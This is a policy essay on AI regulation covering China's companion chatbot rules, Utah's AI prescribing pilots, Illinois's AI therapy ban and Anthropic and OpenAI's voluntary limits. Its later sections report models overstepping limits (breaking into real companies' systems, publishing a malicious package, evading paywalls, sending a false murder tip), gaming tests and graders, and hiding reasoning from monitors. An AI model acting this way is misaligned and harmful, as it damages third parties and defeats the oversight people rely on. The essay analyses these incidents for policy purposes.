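The article of China's Measures that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that goes against "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects. A regulator can therefore use the same inspection to look for dangerous advice and for political dissent. A law that listed only specific harms to users would be much harder to abuse in this way.

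### People who have few others to talk to

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days when she lost him, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. Song Wenxin, 22, told the same reporter that she had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that other users described an "emotional void".

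Their grief doesn't show which side is right. Supporters of the Measures could call it proof of the dependence they were worried about, while Li could reply that people also grieve for friends who were good for them. Song and others in China suspect another motive, that the government wants young women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends, but AP's experts pointed to psychological risks and deaths in the United States.

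Three large companies withdrew the feature because that was simpler than working out who was under 18 and which conversations counted as emotional, although a rule for children can in principle leave adults unaffected. Lawmakers should expect companies to do this whenever a duty is vague and the feature earns little. A longer notice period would make the loss easier for users. The Measures already require companies to let users copy their chat histories and, where possible, to give advance notice before closing a service, but users can't recreate the same character in another app from a copied history.

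For isolated people, the better limits are on how a companion chatbot behaves. Li could have kept her AI boyfriend under a rule that companions must let users leave and may not be designed to replace their friends. Whether a chatbot may also offer isolated people therapy is a separate question, because therapy requires a license.

### Finding the children

A service can't treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors, so age checks affect every adult as well. After the Chinese rules took effect, several companion apps began to require identity documents. This links users' legal names to their highly private messages, and a single leak would expose both.

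Software that guesses ages from behaviour avoids collecting everyone's identity documents but makes mistakes. Suppose a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It flags 900,000 minors and misses 100,000. It also flags 450,000 adults, a third of all the people flagged, who must then prove their age or accept a child's version. The Chinese rules require a way to appeal against such mistakes, but users who appeal will probably have to show identification after all.

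In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media laws. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls need no identity check, because the parent already knows the child's age, but they do little for children whose parents aren't paying attention.

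A separate 2025 California law, written to apply from 2027, takes a more promising approach. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, without having to upload identification, and the device then sends apps only the user's age bracket. The developer of an app that receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range, which would close much of the gap in SB 243. Teenagers can still lie about their age on devices they set up themselves, but that seems more acceptable than identifying every adult.

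### Telling a companion from a friendly assistant

When China published its draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the impact would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text makes clear whether they cover a customer service bot, but not whether they cover the girl's assistant, which both explains algebra and consoles her. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures' definitions and propose adding a list of examples to a general description. They also want users' mental state to count in deciding who is vulnerable, since the Measures single out only the young and the old.

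California's law covers more systems because its test is what a system can do. Before it passed, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could cover a business chatbot that customers could also use for companionship. A personal agent such as a Dot, which remembers past conversations, might also qualify. The broad definition does limited harm because the law's duties are light. If California had combined it with China's ban on virtual partners, many companies might have barred teenagers from general assistants as a precaution.

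McQue reports that as states write chatbot laws, technology companies are seeking definitions that exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out much of what worries lawmakers. Adam Raine, for example, was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion.

A law can avoid most of this by regulating what a system does instead of what kind of product it is. For example, the Kim–Husted bill bars romantic interactions with children, and a company can test any chatbot for romantic talk. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that developers limit phrases such as "I feel", which would apply just as widely. Dependence is harder to test for because it builds up over months of conversations that may each look harmless. If the girl's assistant is kind to her every night and never flirts, claims to be human or asks her to stay, it breaks no rule about behaviour,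 but she may still stop calling her friends.

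## Utah's prescribing pilot and Illinois's ban on AI therapy

American states allow only licensed people to do certain work, including prescribing drugs and providing psychotherapy. A licence shows that someone has trained and passed exams, and the state can revoke it after serious mistakes. Software can pass exams, but nobody can discipline it, so a state that lets AI do such work has to decide which person or company is responsible for the results. Utah has waived its licensing rules for a few named companies, whose systems work under supervision that loosens as evidence builds up. Illinois has banned AI from acting as a therapist.

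### Acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit

On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the process. An adult enters some medical and family history and uploads photos of their face in different lighting. The AI maps the skin, chooses a treatment and can send the prescription straight to a pharmacy. It checks in weekly, and patients who aren't improving move to one of the company's clinicians.

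The AI can choose only among preapproved treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can't order pills, and fixed rules block or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These restrictions probably protect patients more than any later review, because a poor choice among mild creams rarely does lasting damage.

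Utah allows this through a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state suspends particular rules for one company for up to a year and may extend the arrangement twice. Other laws still apply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance or set aside its own money for claims.

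But a state can waive only its own rules. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether only human physicians may prescribe such drugs. Utah's office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't answer Gerke's questions.

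The company's plan, as the press reported it, differs from the conditions that the state has published.

| Stage | The plan in press reports | The state's published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | A physician approves each one for the first 100 patients | Two independent Utah physicians approve each one |
| Review afterwards | Physicians look back each day at the prescriptions of about 500 patients | Physicians look back each week, if they have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and it has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, across hundreds of cases |
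| Long term | Physicians check a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

According to Bruce, the second stage ends at the 500th patient, while KSL reports that it covers about 500 more patients. The bigger difference is that the state's version requires a system to perform well before it advances. If reaching 100 patients were enough, a system could advance even after its physicians had corrected 20 of its prescriptions.

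The company must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance.

### What the refill pilot found

Nolla's pilot followed one that began in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the earlier pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions, and the AI checks a national pharmacy database before it recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

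Utah published five months of results in May, when physicians were still reviewing every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
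| Refer to a physician | Found the AI too cautious | 87 |

The most worrying row is the 65 requests where the AI recommended renewal but the first physician didn't approve it. A second physician reviewed those cases and agreed with the AI in most of them, so at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of recommended renewals. That figure makes the system look slightly better than it should, because cases the first physician had approved weren't reviewed again, and the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

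Doctors disagree with one another too, so 100% agreement between doctors and an AI is the wrong target. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The officials had also started an independent evaluation.

After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate abuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had put off measuring most of them until later phases.

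Members of the state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, because a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision. That level of review lasts only through the first phase, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to what follows, when human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state has since set up a working group with the board, which now sees proposals before the state approves them.

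### How much a clean record proves

Suppose Nolla's AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and that an error with one patient doesn't affect the next. The chance that 100 patients pass without a serious error is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If the error rate *p* were 3%, the chance of 100 clean cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. Higher error rates would make that result even less likely, so 100 clean cases rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. For *n* clean cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

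| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate they can't rule out | Errors at that rate among 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. But a state couldn't learn from the first 100 people whether the AI was safe enough for 100,000.

Utah has improved one of its thresholds. Doctronic could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medication under stricter terms. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions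 and then 99% of the next 1,000.

A threshold for agreement can also let a weaker system through by luck. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance over 500. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. Even if that figure is right, the company could need several hundred more cases to prove it.

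### Harm the reviews would miss

Some harms are too rare for a pilot to find. In rare cases, for example, topical clindamycin causes a serious inflammation of the bowel. If a harm affects one patient in 5,000, there is an 89% chance that none of the first 600 patients would suffer it, but it would affect about 20 patients in 100,000. Drug trials have the same problem, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a medicine. Utah's rule that physicians review every reported injury is a better way to find such harms than a random sample, provided the patient connects the illness with the cream and reports it.

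Other errors are common but hard for a reviewer to notice. If physicians spot only half of the serious errors, finding none in 100 cases rules out only error rates above 6%. Earlier experiments showed how easily people approve bad requests from coding agents. Physicians are better qualified than the testers in those experiments, but in the refill pilot they judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, the physicians may not know that it matters. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request may be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether Doctronic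 should need the patient's health record from an in-person provider, and the state's slides list improved requirements for records among the pilot's changes.

Averages can also hide errors on unusual patients. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients have very dark skin and the AI, which works from photos, treats all five correctly, its error rate for people like them could still be as high as 45%. Acne may also be a symptom of a hormonal disorder that no cream will treat. Reviewers could deal with both problems by checking a larger share of the unusual cases.

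The evidence applies only to the system and task that produced it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar and member of Utah's advisory group, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company was exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of blood clots, and a thousand successful acne prescriptions provide no evidence about that risk. However, the agreement requires the state's written consent for any change to Nolla's plan, so the company cannot expand on its own.

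Staged permission suits acne better than most conditions. Patients can see whether a cream works and can stop using it, and during the second stage a physician will review the prescription soon after it goes out. Utah's office sensibly demands more evidence where a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo. By that standard, 600 clean cases would be far too few for insulin.

### What Illinois forbids

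Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act became law in August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy calls it one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit using AI in therapeutic decision-making. The act bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for some of their own work.

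| Therapists may use AI to | Therapists may not let AI |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments, send reminders and handle bills | Make therapeutic decisions by itself |
| Keep notes and records, with the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions | Talk with clients in the way a therapist would |
| Analyse anonymised data about progress, for the therapist to review | Produce a treatment plan that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved |
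| Find outside services for a client | Detect emotions or mental states |

Illinois's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation on anyone who offers AI therapy, but a person who asks a chatbot for help does not break the law.

Illinois's law had an early effect on Ash, an AI therapy app, without a fine. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded the app saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. Its maker complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but left alone the unregulated chatbots it was supposed to control.

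This complaint has some merit. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, that could cover a general assistant helping a man through his divorce. But the act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, and the makers of general assistants don't usually advertise them as therapists. A prosecutor would have to argue that the assistant's maker was "offering" therapy because users had asked for it. The better reading is probably that the ban covers a product sold as therapy but not a general assistant having the same conversation.

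This gives a company a reason to relabel its product instead of changing it. It could drop the word "therapy" and call its chatbot a wellness coach, which would make it harder for users to tell what the chatbot is for. Someone who loses an app built for people with depression may also turn to a general chatbot, which may have been tested less for that purpose.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. These requirements are much lighter than a ban, and meeting them doesn't show that a chatbot's treatment works.

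### Trials of AI therapy and medical advice

The best-known trial of AI therapy supports a pilot more than a ban. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

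A waiting list is close to the right comparison for people who can't get a therapist, but it is a weak test of whether Therabot can replace one. The trial is less helpful for judging safety. With 106 users, it could easily miss a serious harm that affects fewer than 3% of users, and the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times because a participant seemed to be at risk and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. A commercial product without that supervision might do worse.

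Illinois would probably not allow even a supervised service like this, because the chatbot talks directly with clients. The ban therefore makes it harder to collect the evidence that might justify lifting it.

Evidence on medical advice is less encouraging for general assistants. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time, and did no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Users left out important details, and sometimes missed the right answer when a model offered it.

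That trial used 2024 models, and current ones may be better at asking questions. But the result helps explain why Nolla's narrow design may be safer than an open conversation. Its AI requires photos and structured answers, so it depends less on what a patient thinks to mention. The result also casts doubt on tests that use only finished case notes. In a study of urgent-care cases that Doctronic published in July 2025, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99% of the time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Utah's officials found the data impressive, although urgent care differs from renewing a prescription.

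AI can also advise clinicians instead of patients, though this doesn't help people who have no clinician. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with AI software that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Illinois allows something similar, since therapists may use treatment plans drafted by AI, but they must review and approve them first.

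### Who bears the risk

People who lack adequate behavioural healthcare lose the most from a ban on AI therapy, while patients who already see a good therapist lose very little. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 Utahns lack adequate care. Their alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no help at all, or a friend with no training.

An AI service may not reach the people who need it. Nolla's chief executive presents the acne pilot as a way to help people who would otherwise go without care, and ASCO AI in Oncology notes that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert". But people with a dermatologist nearby can sign up just as easily. Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients served, but that number can't show how many would otherwise have gone without treatment. Asking new patients when they last saw a doctor and whether they had tried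 to get an appointment would be a simple way to start finding out.

The early patients in a pilot bear its risk, and the evidence they help produce mostly benefits later patients. Nolla's early patients also pay a subscription. The first 100 get the most protection, because physicians approve their prescriptions in advance. The next few hundred receive the AI's decision before anyone has checked it, so they ought to know which stage they have joined. They can at least ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour, and they keep the right to sue.

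It is less clear that the right person is responsible. Under Utah's scheme, a physician is the prescriber of record even in the final stage, when that physician may never have seen the case. The scheme still requires a licensed prescriber, but without the judgement a licence is supposed to guarantee. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a licensing framework for the AI itself, with standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah's officials have asked the medical board to consider a version in which a system would undergo an FDA evaluation and then a "digital residency" under state supervision. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

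Staged permission would be harder to apply to therapy. A physician can review an acne prescription in a few minutes, but Therabot's users spent an average of about six hours with it, so checking the first 100 clients would require reviewing about 600 hours of conversation. Harm may also develop slowly, as it can with companion chatbots, and a person who stops replying may have improved or become much worse. These are good reasons to start with mild depression, exclude people in crisis and follow everyone for months after the conversations end. Illinois could permit trials on those terms and still keep its ban on selling untested therapy.

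## The limits Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves in 2026

In Utah, a state office decides when Nolla's AI may prescribe with less supervision. For most assistants, the company that built the model makes that kind of decision. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a finished model and paused some of their work when they thought the risk was too high. These limits are voluntary, so each company can lift its own.

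### Three limits at Anthropic

In April Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its ability to break into computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of partners to help them secure their software. According to Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, the company ruled out a general release only for the time being. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

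On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, this time relying on safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of Anthropic's public models and block prohibited work such as writing malware. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone booking a trip would probably never notice these safeguards, but a network administrator testing her own systems might, because her requests can look much like an attacker's. Partners with access to a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, work without the cyber safeguards.

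The third limit applies to Anthropic itself. On October 9 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work.

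### OpenAI's equivalents

In September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra less than a day before the launch of Dots. The delay resembles the decision on Mythos Preview but came much later in the process. Fortune (2026) reported that, for work inside the company, OpenAI had introduced tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. Anthropic has a similar tool that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

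| Limit | Who decided | What would lift it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for partners only (April) | Anthropic | In practice, better safeguards: a public model of the same class followed in two months | Partners could use the model, and some outside reviewers could read passages cut from its public risk report |
| Safeguards on Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic | A decision by Anthropic | Any customer can test what the model refuses |
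| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Presumably, OpenAI's judgement that it had dealt with the safety concerns | Outsiders could see that the model wasn't on sale, but not judge the reasons |
| Automatic pause on worrying activity (by September) | OpenAI | Staff resolving the alert | OpenAI's own teams |
| No live internet in internal evaluations (October) | Anthropic | Anthropic's confirmation that its security and monitoring work | Only people Anthropic lets in |

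Outsiders can check a limit on a product fairly easily because they can buy the product, but they have to take a company's word for what happens in its own tests. An inspector could at least compare OpenAI's figure of 30 minutes with the logs, whereas Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access leaves more to judgement. However, the 30 minutes start only once the software has detected something, and both companies learned in the summer of 2026 that a lot could go undetected.

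### Models that left their tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. That prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, and on July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, which had gone undetected since January.

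The four cases began in much the same way, as Anthropic explained in a longer report on September 9. An outside partner had built an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the Python software people install. According to Fortune (2026), the package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise. None of the organisations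 had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

The cases in the October report were milder. In those that Anthropic described in detail, Claude began by searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms or collecting information, not by doing a hacking exercise. It sometimes got data without paying the fee or providing the access token the site required, and in other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

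In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in information about killings. On July 18 the model had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages, including this one, and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police.

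CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. It told the public two days later. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticise the company for taking two months to report it. But Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, it told the police within about 19 days of finding out. A law requiring companies to report such incidents promptly once they knew would therefore have saved less than three weeks, while a duty to monitor the tests as they ran would have saved far more time.

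### What the tests mean for products on sale

Anthropic has some good reasons for thinking the behaviour in the four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use. Its testers had removed the usual cyber safeguards and told the models to attack something. The company later ran Fable 5's classifiers on the three cases it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two.

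The October cases are harder to set aside because the tasks were ordinary and Haiku 4.5 had been publicly available for months. A filter that looks for cyberattacks is also unlikely to stop a model from filling in a form. Anthropic believes that clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures, but it accepts that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted its safety training isn't yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots depend on those skills.

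The October limit cuts off Anthropic's own tests from the internet, but Claude can still use the web for paying customers. The limit therefore doesn't protect those customers or the strangers their assistants deal with. That may be defensible, because a customer usually wants one particular task done, while a test might send a model to thousands of random pages. But anyone who read only that Anthropic had switched off the internet could easily think the limit was broader.

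None of this shows how often a consumer's assistant would misbehave. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, but most of the transcripts searched showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to harm an outsider. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection, and measured against those, the seven runs are about one in 1.3 million. That isn't a rate for consumers either, because those transcripts also came from the company's own tests and training, and Claude did the closer inspection.

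Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% would be alarming in a product. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. The same doubt applies to any test that a model recognises as a test.

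Gray Swan, a security startup, has compared products from several companies on the same tasks. In early December 2026 it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. For example, an agent told to fix a faulty program cheats if it alters the test the program has to pass.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
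| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test used only 25 scenarios, and a different set might well reorder the first three, though it probably wouldn't close a gap between 4% and 51%. Two of Google's models differ almost eightfold, so a buyer can't infer much from the company's name. These rates come from scenarios designed to test for cheating, and an assistant ordering a keyboard may have no reason to cheat. Still, a customer comparing Grok with Claude would struggle to discover this difference herself, and neither company has to tell her about it.

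### What companies do well

A company can act on evidence that no regulator has. In February, Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos Preview still in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded it instead of doing the work. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as being impossible to complete or easy to cheat on. An inspector visiting twice a year would have missed the notes, and a legislature would have needed years to write a rule about them.

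Companies can also move quickly. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. By the end of August, it had built the tool that blocks escape attempts. By comparison, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity was still unresolved after ten months.

Nothing in this record suggests that the companies are indifferent. Anthropic published details that embarrassed it and publicly corrected its own account. On July 30, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September 9, the company had concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that it should have relied less on what Claude said it believed.

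### What they can't promise

That correction also shows why a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own incidents. For six weeks the public had an explanation that made the models look better than they were. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff give it confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. This is much better than an internal review, but Anthropic could have declined to sign. Incidents can also come out through government testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own test when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and it reported them on August 4.

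Internal checks can fail even when everyone means well. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer. Some of its software for reading a model's reasoning after the fact would also have missed the worst of the break-ins, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated and no harm was being done. In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking tools reliably caught this behaviour. But Anthropic alone decides whether its monitoring is good enough to restore internet access.

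Rivals are a bigger problem, because a firm that waits six months for better monitoring may lose its customers to one that doesn't. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes one company putting safety before speed from the whole industry doing so together. Anthropic wants the latter, through a lawful mechanism that others can verify, and thinks the world would benefit from having it as soon as possible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or paused some work, but "neither is stopping".

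Some kinds of care don't make a company less competitive, though. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on sale, and it cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Customers have good reason to prefer an agent that actually repairs the program. Whether care helps a company compete depends largely on who is harmed when an agent misbehaves.

Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 requests for information, and in 50 cases the only good source charges a fee that the user hasn't agreed to pay. The first agent stops and reports the problem in those cases, so it completes 950 requests. The second gets around the charge and completes all 1,000. Its users see a better product unless they ask how it got the data. The database owner, who like the Philadelphia police is not a customer, loses 50 payments and may never know. Some of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report resembles the second agent's,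 and a company that trains its model not to act this way makes its product look slightly worse to its customers.

So voluntary limits are weakest when the harm falls on strangers rather than paying customers, and those are the cases where Gabriel and colleagues thought limits mattered most.

### Keeping a model inside the company

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. They say the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who may not be typical of the staff but work closer to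 the models than outside critics do.

Some people in the industry suggest that companies keep their most capable future models for their own use. This would reduce some risks. Criminals can't subscribe to a model that isn't for sale, and a model that never visits hotel web pages can't encounter instructions hidden on them. The company can also run the model on machines it controls and switch it off without breaking a product that millions of people rely on.

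OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out the weakness in relying on delayed releases: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model can cause harm before it has customers if it has tools and a network connection, and companies that develop AI give their models both. According to Mills, unreleased models carried out the hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic's unreleased research model also broke into a third party's system.

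An internal model may also have more dangerous access than a public one, because staff use it to write the company's own code and do its research. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it, for example by altering the results of safety research. If that happened, the company would rely on corrupted evidence to decide whether the model was safe to release. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them, which would make such tampering harder to catch.

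Restricting a model to internal use also removes outside scrutiny. Gray Swan could test GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI sells it, but it can't test a model that OpenAI keeps to itself unless OpenAI agrees. People outside the company would also lose the model's benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and researchers elsewhere might have equally good uses for it. As a compromise, companies could keep the model internal and offer outsiders narrower products built on it, for science or mathematics. That would spread some of the benefits, but it wouldn't make the model any safer inside the company.

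### Making a voluntary limit harder to drop

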